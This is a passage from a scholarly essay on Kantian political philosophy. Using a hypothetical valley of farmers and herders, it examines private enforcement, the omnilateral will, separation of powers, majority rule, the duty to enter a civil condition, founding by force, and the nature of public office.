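A Kantian can still object that the owners decide whether this continues. When the contracts end, they may raise their prices, stop serving the remoter farms or sell the business to a local family or an AI company. None of this would violate their customers' rights, because the owners would only be deciding what to do with what was theirs. Competition would give the customers some protection, but the agency has no competitors. The customers might well feel safe anyway. Christmas quotes the philosopher Elizabeth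 Anscombe's remark that she might feel as safe in a place that the Mafia ran smoothly as many people do under governments.

Varden argues that a private enforcement agency cannot even give its clients the assurance they hired it to provide. It is another private person and could put its own interests before theirs, so they would need a second agency to protect them from the first, a third to protect them from the second, and so on. She thinks that only an impartial person who represents everyone and has no private interests in the matter can end this regress. But states also consist of people with private interests, and citizens who appoint inspectors to watch the police may wonder who will watch the inspectors. No human being fits Varden's description, so her solution must concern the position that officials hold rather than the officials themselves.

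Like the unerring arbiter, the agency has no correct answer to give about the strip of grass by the marsh. If it draws a line there anyway, Ana and Ben may have to accept it because they signed a contract agreeing to do so. Ben's daughter, who inherits his goats, has signed nothing. The agency must either impose the line on her, which would be making law for someone who is not its client, or leave her out and no longer protect everyone.

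The owners could remove these objections by giving up their ownership. They could guarantee protection to everyone by right, define each employee's powers by law and let a legislature acting for the whole valley make the rules. A Kantian would then have no reason to call the agency private, whatever its name or history. But these changes would also give it powers over Ben's daughter that no customer had transferred to it. Nozick's claim that the state has no rights of its own would then be false, and Kantians would still have to explain to her how the legislature could act for her.

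## The omnilateral will and the institutions that can speak for it

Suppose the valley now has a legislature. Its land law lets anyone acquire unowned land by fencing at least three sides and registering it, and forbids grazing on registered land without the owner's permission. Ana registers her field, including the strip of grass by the marsh. Ben's daughter, who has taken over the goats, never voted for this law and would have voted against it. Kant holds that the law can still come from the omnilateral will of everyone subject to it, including her.

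### What the omnilateral will is not

For Kant, a will is omnilateral because of the form of its decisions, not the number of people who want them. In such a will, each decides "the same thing for all and all for each" (6:313–314). The land law has this form because it gives Ben's daughter the same power to acquire land as Ana. An order simply handing Ana's field to the herders would not have it, however many people signed the order. Suppose seventy of the valley's hundred residents would like the field to become common pasture. Legislators might find this useful to know, but these are still seventy private choices, and they can no more bind the other thirty residents than one private choice could.

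Unanimity looks like a better candidate, since Kant accepts the old maxim that nobody wrongs himself by what he decides for himself (6:313), but a unanimous vote covers only those who took part, so it would not settle anything for children born later or newcomers. Requiring unanimity would also let one voter block a law that everybody else needed. In a private note quoted in *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure* (2025), Kant says that a constitution would require unanimity among good people, but that among people as they are it takes only enough agreement to force the others.

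The omnilateral will is not a bargain struck long ago, since the people who made it could not bind their descendants. Nor is it an arrangement that benefits everyone, because benefiting people does not entitle anyone to force them into it. Kant grants that people might be happier in a state of nature or under a despot, but by the well-being of a state he means the agreement of its constitution with principles of right (6:318).

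### The original contract as a test of laws

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant treats the original contract, by which a people forms itself into a state, as an idea of reason, not necessarily a historical event. It obliges legislators to make only laws that could have come from the united will of a whole people (8:297). A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly consent to it. If they could, they have a duty to consider it just, even if they would probably refuse now.

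Kant says, for example, that a whole people could not agree to a law giving a certain class a hereditary privilege of ruling. This seems to be because nobody could agree to it for himself and his children without giving up his equal standing, and Kant says in the same essay that no contract can make a person cease to be his own master (8:293). He also argues that a war tax is not unjust merely because subjects think the war unnecessary, since the war might be unavoidable and the tax indispensable. But a whole people could not agree to the tax if the government taxed some landowners and exempted others of the same rank.

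In the valley, a law that let only the descendants of the first settlers register land would fail the test. The rule about three fenced sides would pass, as would a rule requiring two sides or four, and the test leaves the choice among them to the legislature.

*Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure* treats the test as a weakened form of the categorical imperative, Kant's requirement that people act only on principles they could will as universal laws. A moral principle must hold for all rational beings at all times, but two peoples can adopt different land laws that both pass the weaker test. The chapter concludes that the test ensures that some rules order citizens' external freedom, but does not guarantee that those rules have particular contents, such as a list of human rights. That may understate what the test excludes, since the chapter also says that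 a ruler must respect everyone's innate freedom and equality. Still, the test leaves a lot open, and Ben's daughter cannot use it to show that the valley should have required four fenced sides.

Kant took the idea of a general will from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had also distinguished it from a sum of private wills. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau required citizens to assemble and make their laws in person. He thought the English were free only while electing their parliament. Kant requires no such assembly. Deputies can make laws for a people, and in the meantime so can a king, provided he governs by the laws that a people of mature reason would prescribe for itself (7:91). This lets Kant apply the general will to the states of his own day, few of which would have satisfied Rousseau. It also weakens the connection with what citizens actually think, whereas in Rousseau's assembly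 even outvoted citizens take part in making the law.

On the chapter's reading, only the king is entitled to carry out the thought-experiment and judge whether he has done it properly, and subjects have no right to resist if he has not. They may complain in print (8:304). In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant adds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity (8:381), which the chapter takes to be another version of the same test. A ruler who can succeed only by hiding his plan should see that it is unjust. But Kant admits that a plan that can be made public is not necessarily just, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything (8:384–385).

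### Why there are three branches

The omnilateral will is an idea of reason, so institutions must do practical work such as keeping a land register. Kant says that the sovereign represents the people, and Ripstein takes this to mean that the people can speak and act together only through institutions. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, he assigns the unilateralism problem to a legislature, the assurance problem to an executive and the indeterminacy problem to courts.

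The executive works partly by threats. If Ben's daughter keeps her goats out of the field only because she fears a fine, she looks no better off than if she feared Ana's guard dogs. Ripstein answers that a law made for everyone authorizes the fine, so she can yield to it without becoming a means to Ana's private purposes. He also considers the threat secondary to the remedies that restore what others have taken. But his answer about the fine depends on whether the law really is made for everyone.

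Courts have to give every legal dispute a single authorized answer. Ripstein does not think this requires a code that covers every case, since judges can also work from precedent if the legal system authorizes them to.

No branch can do its work alone. Wardens and judges need a legislature to authorize them, but the legislature needs them too. Without an executive, Ben's daughter would have to accept laws and verdicts with no assurance that Ana would do the same. Without courts, the two women would have no way to settle their rival readings of the land law.

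Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, emphasize that for Kant the need for a civil condition with a defined constitutional form is a postulate of practical reason. Ripstein's derivation, by contrast, may make the constitution look like something Kant proves from the concept of a right. The two accounts are compatible, since someone can accept a postulate without proof and still ask why the condition it requires has three branches.

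### The practical syllogism and despotism

Kant compares the legislator, the ruler (the executive) and the judge to the three propositions of a practical syllogism (6:313), which reasons from a general principle to a decision about a particular case. The law is the major premise, the executive's command to follow it is the minor premise, and the judge's verdict is the conclusion. In the valley, the major premise would be that nobody may graze animals on registered land without permission. The executive would order people to comply and give wardens the means to remove stray animals. The verdict would be that Ben's daughter must take her goats off the strip and pay for the grass.

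The comparison is not perfect. We might expect the minor premise to be that these goats are on registered land, but the judge decides that. On Ripstein's reading, Kant, like Aristotle, thinks that a person reasoning through a practical syllogism takes up means and concludes with an action, so the executive's part is to supply the means. A more serious difficulty is that one person can go through a whole syllogism alone. The comparison shows that making a law and carrying it out are different acts, but Kant needs another reason for giving them to different people.

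His reason is that combining them leads to despotism. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he describes a despot as a ruler who carries out laws he has made himself, and so treats the public will as his private will (8:352). Suppose the valley's legislature takes over the wardens. It decides that Ben's daughter has too many goats and sends the wardens to take five. She asks which law she has broken, and the deputies reply that their decision is the law. She cannot tell whether this is an act of the state or just a few powerful people doing what they think best. Ripstein similarly argues that if judges can change the rule to suit the case, they subject the loser to force rather than law.

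Kant therefore limits the executive to decrees, which concern particular cases and which it can change (6:316). The legislature may dismiss the ruler or reform his administration, but may not punish him, because punishment is an executive act (6:317). B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka argue that the legislature ranks higher because the ruler and the judge are subject to its laws. Bailey (2024), in *Ambiguous sovereignty*, agrees that both are subject to its laws but doubts that this explains the whole hierarchy. He finds Kant's conception of sovereignty ambiguous and thinks that political judgement, rather than law alone, has to resolve the ambiguity. Kant does seem to use the word in more than one way. He gives sovereignty to the legislator at 6:313, while Ripstein takes all three branches together to be the sovereign.

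The more familiar argument for separating powers is that it prevents abuse. Montesquieu made this argument in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), and in the political philosopher Philip Pettit's modern version, general rules and complicated procedures make arbitrary power harder to organize. On this view, any equally effective way of controlling rulers could replace separation. Kant's argument would apply even to a government that nobody expected to abuse its power. If the same deputies make the law and carry it out, Ben's daughter cannot appeal to a law that is independent of their current decision, even if they always decide kindly.

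Pettit would not be satisfied with kindness either, since he counts power over others that they cannot control as domination, even if no one uses it. He and Kant differ more over what they want the branches to explain. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit distinguishes whether a state's monopoly of power is legitimate from whether the state has an independent right to coerce its citizens. Kant's branches are supposed to explain that right. A Kantian can still welcome them as a safeguard, which may matter more to most citizens because real officials are seldom as good as the ones in these examples.

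### How a legislature could act for everyone

Ben's daughter can accept all this and still ask why the nine deputies in the assembly hall speak for her. On Ripstein's account, they do so even without her agreement because they act in a lawful form. Public law defines their powers, and they use those powers to make general rules that also bind themselves.

But somebody must have made the law that defines the deputies' powers. Kant anticipates this difficulty, saying that even if all external laws were positive laws, a natural law would have to come first to establish the lawgiver's authority to bind others by his choice (6:224). If this natural law is the innate right to freedom, as *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure* suggests, the chain of authorizing laws ends there. That right still does not explain why these nine people should be the deputies and not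 nine others. Ripstein explains how a legislature must act better than he explains how a particular group becomes one, and the group may have taken power by force.

Kant's text also allows a stronger reading, on which lawgiving is itself an act of the omnilateral will. He says that the general united will consists of three persons, one of whom is the legislator (6:313). On this reading, the deputies do not receive permission from a separate will. Similarly, a company's decision comes into being when the board votes in the proper way, and the board is not reporting a decision that the shareholders had already made. This removes the gap between the people and their spokesmen, but makes it harder to see how the spokesmen could get the people's will wrong. A defender would have to say that a law which fails the test of the original contract is not an act of the omnilateral will. Yet Kant expects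 subjects to obey many imperfect laws, so their duty to obey would need some other explanation.

George Pavlakos, a legal philosopher, wants more than either reading provides. In *Democratic Law in the State of Nature* (Blog of the APA, 2026), he argues that juridical rights must be democratic to count as rights at all. He thinks collective lawmaking is given the wrong basis by most readers of Kant, who begin with individual rights and bring in collective lawmaking later to secure them. If people were entitled to a share in making law only because of their equal innate right, a lottery that gave everyone one equal input would be enough, and he does not think a lottery would amount to democratic lawgiving.

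He proposes instead that people whose actions affect one another's freedom already stand in a relation of joint authorship. When I deliberate morally about charity, by contrast, I take others into account but decide for myself what principle I can will. A traffic light makes crossing the road consistent with everyone's freedom because it comes from collective lawgiving on behalf of everyone subject to it. Institutions stabilize relations of joint authorship and give them a definite form, but they do not create them. So Ana and Ben lacked institutions but were never in a fully pre-political condition.

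This gives Ben's daughter a better answer than that the deputies followed the rules, since it makes her an author of the law. But it is unclear what she did as an author. If authorship requires actual participation, two strangers who pass on a road can hardly have legislated together. If it does not, Pavlakos is closer to Kant's idea of possible consent than his language suggests. Joint authorship also does not decide who gets the strip of grass when the authors disagree. The view fits poorly with Kant's willingness to let a king make laws without consulting anyone, although Pavlakos does not claim that all law is transparently democratic and offers his account as a reconstruction.

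*Democracy as Public Law* also gives citizens a larger part, but locates it in actual democratic procedures. It argues that public law is the rule of the public, which authorizes and controls its rulers and also makes laws that reflect its own reasons. It rejects the view that public law unites people politically so that they can enjoy rights they already have. On this account, we can observe the connection between citizens and laws, but a law made without democratic procedures has a much weaker claim to speak for the people, even if they could all accept its content.

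### Whether a majority is only a larger unilateral will

The nine deputies pass the land law by five votes to four. When Ana and ninety-nine neighbours formed an association, their agreement was still a private will in relation to Ben, because he was not part of it. The deputies are also particular people, with opinions and barley fields. An opponent can object that five of them have now imposed their private will on Ben's daughter, as Ana once imposed hers on Ben, even though they met in an official building and followed a procedure.

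Kant knew this objection and used a version of it himself. He says that democracy in the strict sense is necessarily a despotism, because it sets up an executive power in which everyone decides about one person and, if need be, against him (8:352). That person does not agree, so the "everyone" who decides is not everyone. Kant objects here to a crowd that both makes law and carries it out, not to majorities as such. Since a whole people cannot be expected to agree, he accepts majority votes, and in a large people only the votes of deputies. But he adds that the principle of accepting a majority must itself have general agreement, through a contract (8:296).

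That contract is again only an idea. Ana could not hold Ben to a bargain merely because he would have been sensible to make it, so it is not obvious why possible consent should help the deputies. The best reply seems to be that the deputies' authority comes from the need for a common power to make law if people are to have conclusive rights, and that possible consent only limits how they may use it. This reply depends on the earlier arguments about acquisition, assurance and judgement, so it gives a Lockean who rejected those arguments no new reason to accept the deputies' authority.

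Someone who accepts the need for a common lawmaker can distinguish the five deputies from Ana's association. The deputies' law binds them as well as Ben's daughter. They act under a procedure that belongs equally to the four who lost, and she can campaign for deputies who will repeal the law (who may vote is a further question). None of these differences comes from the number of deputies in favour. In an extract published as *Waldron on Democracy*, Jeremy Waldron likewise denies that a group may impose a decision on others just because more people favour it than oppose it. He thinks majority rule makes moral sense only under certain conditions, and free speech is among the most obvious of them.

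Kant's test for right does not depend on the deputies' motives. If one of the five voted for the law because he grows barley, the law still gives everyone the same power to acquire land. Whether he abused his position is a separate question about public office.

The objection is harder to answer for a permanent minority. Suppose the valley has sixty farmers and forty herders, and for thirty years every disputed land law has gone the farmers' way. Each law is general, and a whole people could have agreed to it, so each passes Kant's test on its own. A Kantian could apply the test to the laws as a body and ask whether anyone could consent to an arrangement in which his side always loses. Herding in the valley passes from parent to child, so the arrangement would be close to the hereditary ruling class that Kant says no people could accept. This goes beyond what Kant wrote, but without some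 extension like this, the form of law gives the herders very little protection.

### Law, freedom and force

In the *Anthropology* (1798), Kant classifies political conditions by whether they contain freedom, law that limits freedom, and force. He says law without force is only an empty recommendation, so law and freedom need force to have any effect (7:330–331).

| Condition | Law | Freedom | Force |
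|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | yes | yes | no |
| Despotism | yes | no | yes |
| Barbarism | no | no | yes |
| Republic | yes | yes | yes |

The Kant Lexicon's entry *Despotism* also lists savagery, freedom without law or force, which appears in the related lectures and notes. The entry gives a second definition of despotism, in which the same person holds legislative and executive authority. The two definitions fit together if "freedom" means independence of another's choice. When the person who makes the rules also enforces them, his subjects have law and force but not freedom, because they live under his private will.

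Kant says that only a republic deserves to be called a true civil constitution, and by "republic" he means a state as such, not a democracy (7:331). Anarchy is not a civil condition because nobody can assure anyone of his rights, even if everyone recognizes the same laws. Neither is barbarism. A gang that controls the valley by force may keep the roads safe, but it has no law under which Ben's daughter could claim anything from it.

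Despotism is harder to classify. It falls short of Kant's true civil constitution, yet he says that a constitution that conforms to right only to a small degree is better than none (8:373n), and he tells autocrats to govern in a republican spirit while their subjects go on obeying. This suggests that a despotism can be a defective civil condition. Whether it is one seems to depend on how much law is left. A king who publishes general rules, keeps to them and lets judges apply them gives his subjects something to appeal to, even though he wrote the rules himself. If he changes them whenever they get in his way, his subjects no longer live under law, and their condition is closer to barbarism.

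## The duty to leave the state of nature and the permission to compel others

Suppose that before the valley had a legislature, Ana proposed a common court and Ben refused because he preferred to settle his own affairs, although he did not think she was dishonest. Kant thinks that Ben had a duty to accept and that Ana was entitled to force him. Under what Kant calls the postulate of public right, people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to leave the state of nature and enter a rightful condition together (6:307).

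Capps and Rivers describe the duty to leave the state of nature as a perfect duty, which people owe to each other and may force each other to fulfil. A duty of charity would leave people some choice about when to act on it, and nobody could enforce it. Capps and Rivers also report that in 1784 Kant told his students no one had yet realized that joining others under public right is our most basic positive obligation, though Hobbes and Rousseau had "some thoughts about this" (27:1337). This claim is hard to reconcile with Kant's denial, in the same lectures, that anyone has a natural obligation to enter civil society.

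### From Ulpian's precepts to a common court

Kant prepares for the postulate in the introduction to the Doctrine of Right, where he reinterprets three precepts of the Roman jurist Ulpian: live honourably, wrong no one, and give each his own (6:236–237). He concedes that he may be reading more into them than Ulpian had in mind.

Kant turns living honourably into the duty of rightful honour, which forbids Ben to let others use him as a mere means. Ben must also wrong no one, even if he has to give up all company to do so. Kant thinks "Give each his own" makes no sense as it stands, because nobody can give a person what that person already has. He replaces it with a duty to enter a society in which each can keep what is his, "if you cannot help associating with others".

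Because of the assurance problem, Ben can hardly be honourable without wronging someone while he lives next to Ana without a common authority. A common court would remove this conflict, but so would living entirely alone. The duty to enter a civil condition therefore depends on people being unable to avoid each other.

In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant accordingly says that someone who lives near me in a lawless condition already wrongs me, even if he has done nothing to me, because he gives me no security (8:349n). I may force him either to join me under civil laws or to leave my neighbourhood. Ana could demand this of Ben, but Ben could demand the same of her, and he was there first. Moving away would not free him from the duty for long, because he would have the same duty towards the people in the next valley.

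### No wrong to each other, and wrong in the highest degree

Kant then makes the puzzling claim that people who intend to stay in lawless freedom do each other no wrong when they feud, but do wrong in the highest degree by willing to stay there (6:307–308).

Suppose Ana and Ben have both rejected a court. He grazes his goats on her barley, she takes two of the goats, and he burns her fence. Neither can complain, because each has insisted on acting on private judgement, and what holds for one holds for the other. Kant's example is an army that promises a besieged garrison safe passage and then mistreats the soldiers as they march out. The army cannot complain if its enemy later does the same. But in doing so, both sides deprive the concept of right of all validity and hand everything over to violence. Kant calls this a formal wrong, as opposed to a material wrong against a particular person.

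On Ripstein's reading in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, there is no material wrong because nobody yet has a right to keep others away from goods. The wrong is formal because nobody could ever have such a right if people stayed in this condition. This reading applies Kant's claim only to goods, a limit Kant himself does not set. But the limit seems necessary, because Ana's right to her own body does not depend on a court. If Ben killed her in the feud, it would be very hard to believe he had done her no wrong.

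It is also unclear who suffers the formal wrong. If it wrongs nobody in particular, nobody seems to have a right that would justify using force against it. The best answer is probably that the situation changes when Ana or Ben asks for a court. While both refuse, neither has a complaint against the other. Once Ana is willing and Ben is not, he is keeping her in a condition where she can have no secure rights. Ripstein says that someone who resists entering a rightful condition wrongs the person who demands it.

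### The permission to compel, step by step

Kant gives the permission to use force in two places. In the earlier one, he derives it from the possibility of ownership (6:256). He states some of the steps below but leaves the third and fourth unstated.

1. People must be able to own external things (6:246).
2. They can own them conclusively only in a civil condition (6:256).
3. Ana and Ben are in a civil condition with each other only if the same public law covers both of them.
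4. By refusing to come under a common law, Ben prevents Ana from having a conclusive right to anything he disputes.
5. Force that opposes a hindrance to freedom under universal laws is consistent with that freedom (6:231).
6. So Ana may force Ben to enter a civil condition with her.

A Lockean will object that Ben has not hindered anything. He has only declined to help build an institution, and people do not usually wrong others by declining to help. Kant's best reply is that Ben also stays in the valley, uses the land and acts on his own view of who may use it. If he gave way whenever Ana claimed something, they would have no dispute, and she would have no permission to force him.

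In the later passage, Kant infers from the lack of a competent judge that each person may force the others to leave the state of nature, even if they are all well-disposed (6:312). He then appeals to property, which this inference does not seem to require. He says that whatever people have acquired is provisional, and that if nothing belonged to anyone even provisionally, there would be no command to leave the state of nature (6:313). Anyone who finds provisional ownership incoherent will therefore reject both versions of the argument.

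Everyone has this permission, so Ben may use it against Ana if she is the one who refuses. It does not entitle either of them to win the dispute. Kant says that the owner may make others enter a civil constitution "along with him" (6:256), so if Ana compels Ben, she must come under the same law and judge as he does. If she drags Ben before her brother, who always sides with her, she has used force on him without taking him out of the state of nature. Kant doesn't say how much force she may use. Presumably she may not kill him, since he could not then enter a civil constitution with her.

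### Obligation without consent

If Ana may force Ben into a civil condition, his obligation to obey its laws cannot depend on his having agreed to them. Varden (2008), in *Kant's Non-Voluntarist Conception of Political Obligations*, argues that this follows from the purpose of a civil condition. For Locke, a civil condition was only a prudent remedy, which people may turn down. On Varden's reading of Kant, living under public law is part of treating one another rightfully, and would be even if nobody ever gave in to temptation. Ben therefore has a duty to live under public law whether or not he consents, just as he has a duty not to hit people. She concludes that liberals should not regard voluntary agreement as the basis of political obligation, even as an ideal that real states fail to meet.

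Slenzok and Trzcionka quote Varden's explanation of why nobody can have a right to refuse. Someone with that right, she says, would also have a right to coerce others on behalf of property relations that are not rightful, and so to subject them to his arbitrary choices. This does not follow in every case. Ben could refuse the court and never force anyone to do anything, grazing his goats wherever nobody stops him and moving on when somebody does. He would then subject nobody to his choices. But he could not call anything his own except his body and what he was holding, so Varden's argument still applies to nearly everyone who would want to refuse.

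Her argument will not persuade a Lockean, who thinks that Ben's claims can bind others before there is a state.

### The founding problem

When Ana forces Ben into court, no legislature has authorized her to. She has chosen when to act, and probably who will judge. Kant objects to Ana's fence because it rested only on her own choice, and the court also began with her choice alone.

Christmas points out that somebody has to take the first steps towards an omnilateral authority before there is one. In a passage that Slenzok and Trzcionka quote, he asks how people who are not even entitled to fix the boundaries of their own land could be entitled to monopolize force and fix everybody's. He thinks the earliest of these steps must be permissible, because a rightful condition is impossible without them. But a Lockean can then defend Ana's fence in the same way, in places where no convention yet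 settles what counts as acquiring land.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that it is not enough for each individual to want a lawful constitution, because they must all will it together. He adds that in practice we can expect a state to begin only by force (8:371). He also suspects that the earliest peoples came under law because somebody overpowered them (6:339–340).

Kant can accept much of Christmas's argument, since he also permits people to acquire land unilaterally, provided that they do so with a civil condition in view. They disagree mainly about what such acts achieve. A Lockean holds that Ana can make the field hers by enclosing it, whereas Kant holds that neither the fence nor the court gives her authority over Ben. She may take him to a judge, but she may not decide his case herself.

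A Kantian might add that Ana imposes no new duty when she forces Ben into court, because he already had a duty to leave the state of nature. This is van der Vossen's defence of the fence, applied to the court, and a Kantian who rejected it for the field has to explain why it works for the court. The explanation seems to be that a duty to respect the field limits Ben for Ana's benefit, whereas a court limits them both. This is a real difference, but Ana still makes a choice for Ben, because his duty is to enter some civil condition with his neighbours and she has decided which one.

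### A presumption in favour of staying

Slenzok and Trzcionka go further than Christmas, arguing that the innate right to freedom gives people a duty to stay in the state of nature. Everyone has this right before there is a state, so forcing Ben into one violates it unless public law would make him less subject to other people's choices. They think public law would make him more subject to them, because of the power it gives legislators. The duty is only a presumption, which would give way if, for example, a stateless society led to constant war between rival enforcers.

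Some critics accuse Kant of what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy. Demsetz objected that other economists compared flawed real markets with a perfect government. The critics say Kant likewise dwells on the defects of anarchy and trusts rulers to behave well. The charge is fair to some of his remarks about enlightened kings, but less fair to his main argument, which also imagines people without a state as much better than real people.

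They also doubt that the state would give Ben what it promises. Kant calls the sovereign the supreme proprietor of the land (6:323–324), and they object that nobody can own anything under a supreme proprietor. But Kant says this proprietorship is only an idea, which represents everyone's holdings as parts of one public system. A court that decides whether a field is Ana's does not become its owner by doing so.

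Even if Slenzok and Trzcionka's argument against force succeeds, it does not support a duty to stay in the state of nature. If everyone in the valley freely agreed to set up a legislature, leaving the state of nature would violate nobody's freedom. Slenzok and Trzcionka could answer that a state, as they define it, taxes people and forbids competing courts whether or not those people agree, so it will sooner or later coerce someone who never joined. That is a reason not to force public law on Ben's daughter, but it doesn't give people who want a common law a reason to do without one.

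### The warlord and the rich man

Suppose a warlord rides into the valley with two hundred men, takes a third of the barley and announces that he is founding a state. When Ana protests, he replies that, according to Kant, each person may force the others to leave the state of nature, and that he is merely the one strong enough to do it.

On a Kantian view, he may force the people of the valley only into a condition that also binds him. If he judges every dispute himself, including those about the barley, they are living under his will and he is still in a state of nature with them. They then have the same permission to use force against him, and they would use it properly by making him answer to a court.

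His sincerity does not matter much. He may honestly intend to appoint judges once the valley is calm, but Kant's test of right depends on what his force makes people submit to, not on his motives, which Ana cannot read anyway. Even a well-meaning founder cannot set up every institution in the first week, but he can publish his rules immediately, hold his own men to them and let somebody else hear complaints about the barley. The longer he delays, the weaker his claim to be founding anything.

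In *Leaving the State of Nature*, Varden retells Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of a subtler founder. After long fighting between rich and poor, a rich man proposes that they all unite under laws that will protect the weak and exempt no one. The others agree at once. Only the people who expect to profit see that the laws will mostly protect what the rich already have. Unlike the warlord, this man binds himself by the law he founds.

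Ana, who has a field while Ben has none, is in something like the rich man's position. A Kantian can say that the new legislature may regulate property and need not simply confirm what people held when they entered. But Kant also says that public law contains no duties beyond those of private right (6:306), and he treats first possession as a way of acquiring land. Requiring a founder to submit to his own law excludes the warlord, but it doesn't prevent a lawful order from favouring those who took possession first.

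### Lawful form and bad origins

Suppose the warlord dies and his daughter takes over. She publishes general laws, calls an assembly to make new ones, and appoints judges who sometimes rule against her. Her government exists only because of her father's conquest, but Kant thinks people must still obey it. He says it is pointless for people who already live under civil law to argue about whether force or a contract came first (6:318). Although he thinks nobody has a right to start a revolution, he even holds that if one succeeds, the people must obey the new government (6:323).

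Varden (2010), in *Kant's Non-Absolutist Conception of Political Legitimacy*, argues that Kant does not defend whoever is in power, though these remarks can make him sound as if he does. On her reading, a state must meet certain institutional requirements before anyone has political obligations to it. Ben's family would then have owed the father no obedience. They owe it to the daughter's government because of how that government makes and applies law, and the conquest was still a wrong.

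This is the best Kantian answer to the founding problem. Christmas is right that somebody has to act unilaterally, but the founder's act is a cause of the institutions, not the source of their authority, just as a judge appointed on a minister's whim can still have jurisdiction. One drawback is that a conqueror who wants his family to rule lawfully knows that good institutions will eventually be enough. The answer also leaves open when the obligation begins, since the daughter might publish laws in spring and appoint judges three years later.

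Elijah doubts that lawful form is enough. On his interpretation, Kant treats the state as the people's agent, able to speak for them because of a "noumenal" authorization, a kind of consent that no one could ever observe. Elijah cannot accept this account and replaces the authorization with actual popular control, so the daughter's government would speak for the valley only if the people there controlled it. This would make it easier to say when her authority began, and it would also deny authority to the enlightened king whom Kant was willing to accept.

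Varden adds that the answer may differ from one inhabitant to another. She thinks it is a mistake to treat an actual society as either wholly in the state of nature or wholly in civil society, because even a country founded on freedom can contain pockets of lawless violence. If the daughter's judges hear farmers but send herders away, Ana has a court and Ben's family does not. Varden (2025), in *Kant on Political Obligations*, proposes that work by women and minority scholars on systemic oppression gives us reason to rethink the theory of political obligation. The argument for compelling Ben was that a common court would secure his rights as well as Ana's. If the court will not hear him, that argument gives him much less reason to obey.

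### Why this state and not its neighbour

Suppose the valley has no government but lies between two states, both with fair laws and honest courts. Kant's argument shows that Ana and Ben need a common authority, but either state could provide it. Huber argues that justifying legitimate authority is not enough to justify a state with a particular territory, and that Kantians find this gap unusually hard to close because they start from the problem of unilateral property claims, which is the same on both sides of every border.

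The requirement of unavoidable interaction gives some guidance, since people have to share a court with those they cannot help dealing with. But Ana sells her barley in the eastern state, and Ben takes his goats to summer pasture in the western one. If each of them has to share a court with everyone they deal with, the valley belongs in both states. If they only have to share one with each other, the valley could belong in either.

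A Kantian has a better answer to annexation. Suppose the valley has joined the western state, and the eastern state moves its border over it one night, keeping every law and judge in place. The permission to compel is a permission to take people out of the state of nature. The people of the valley have already left it, so the eastern state's force opposes no hindrance to anyone's freedom. The wrong would be hard to explain if lawful form were all that mattered. Kant reasons in a similar way when he denies that states may force one another under a common constitution (8:355–356). Elijah counts annexation among the difficulties for theories that justify states by what they do, and again appeals to popular control.

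This does not help before the valley has joined either state. If Ana and her friends try to bring everyone under the eastern courts while Ben and his friends try to bring everyone under the western ones, both groups are using the permission correctly, and the stronger group will win. Kant can explain why Ben should obey the eastern state once it governs him under law, but not why that state, rather than the western one, was entitled to establish its rule there first. Huber thinks that Kant's defence of the state can survive only if Kantians revise it radically. A Kantian who does not want to revise it that much has to accept that history decides where borders run, even if they separate Ben from his relatives.

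## Public office and acting in the name of the people

Whatever a state's borders, particular people have to run its government. Suppose the valley's legislature sets a tax for the upkeep of the road and appoints Clara as road commissioner. She collects the tax and hires companies to do the repairs. She also wants a bigger house and has a brother who needs work. When she takes forty coins in tax from Ben's daughter, she has purposes of her own, just as Ana did when she fenced the field. Kantians have to explain how taking the coins can still be the valley's act and not just Clara's.

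### What makes a position public

A public office is a position whose powers the law defines and whose holder uses them for public purposes. Ripstein's first condition, in the seventh chapter of *Force and Freedom*, is a mandate. The mandate of Clara, an official, specifies whom she taxes, at what rate, and what she spends the money on. She has to use judgement in applying it, but Ripstein insists that she stay within its terms, in passages quoted in Garofalo's *Innate Right, Indeterminacy, and Official Discretion* (2023).

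She must also use her powers for the purposes the law attaches to them. Ripstein rules out private purposes, and adds that officials may not use their office to make the world better in ways unrelated to their mandate. So a private purpose need not be selfish. If Clara gives the road money to a school because she cares about children, she is using other people's money for a purpose she chose herself.

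Ana also has a legal power, since she can put others under a duty by registering a field. The law lets her use that power for any purpose, whereas Clara has her powers only for the sake of the road.

Finally, the powers belong to the office, not the person. Clara cannot sell them, leave them to her brother or take them with her when she retires. Her successor can collect on a tax bill she issued. *Toward a Theory of Office* (2025) describes the same separation in constitutional government generally, where laws delegate powers to offices rather than persons. As a private citizen, Clara may still complain about the tax and vote against the deputies who imposed it.

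Ripstein's account of private relationships in *Authority and Coercion* suggests why the separation matters. Someone who manages the affairs of a person who cannot freely consent, such as a parent or a trustee, may not use that position for his own ends. Ripstein asks whether professors may have their graduate students house-sit and preserve vegetables from the garden. He thinks this may exploit students whose prospects depend on the professor, even if the work does them no harm and they agreed to it. Clara would do something similar if she asked Ben's daughter to help with the beehives while deciding the daughter's appeal against a tax bill.

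None of this requires Clara to be devoted to the road. Ripstein says a legal system can work well even if many of its officials care only about doing their job and collecting their pay. Similarly, an actor can take a part for the money and still speak lines that someone else wrote. In that sense, a person with private purposes can perform an act that is not her own. The comparison fails where the law does not tell Clara what to do and she has to decide for herself.

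### Acts that look alike from outside

Both Clara and a robber can take forty coins from Ben's daughter by threatening her. On Ripstein's account, a state may do things that no private person may do, because a rightful condition requires them. Clara therefore does not need a right lent to her by a private person who was entitled to take the coins. Spending the money well does not distinguish her from the robber, who might also use it to mend the road.

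His main example is support for the poor. Someone who depends entirely on other people's generosity can do nothing without their permission, and nobody could agree to an arrangement that might put him in that position. The state must therefore support people in extreme need, and it may tax others to pay for it. Better-off people cannot easily object, because their right to exclude others from their property depends on the same general will. A robber who gave his takings to the poor would still leave them dependent on his generosity. If Clara charges Ben's daughter fifty coins when the law sets the charge at forty, and keeps the extra ten, she takes it as a robber would.

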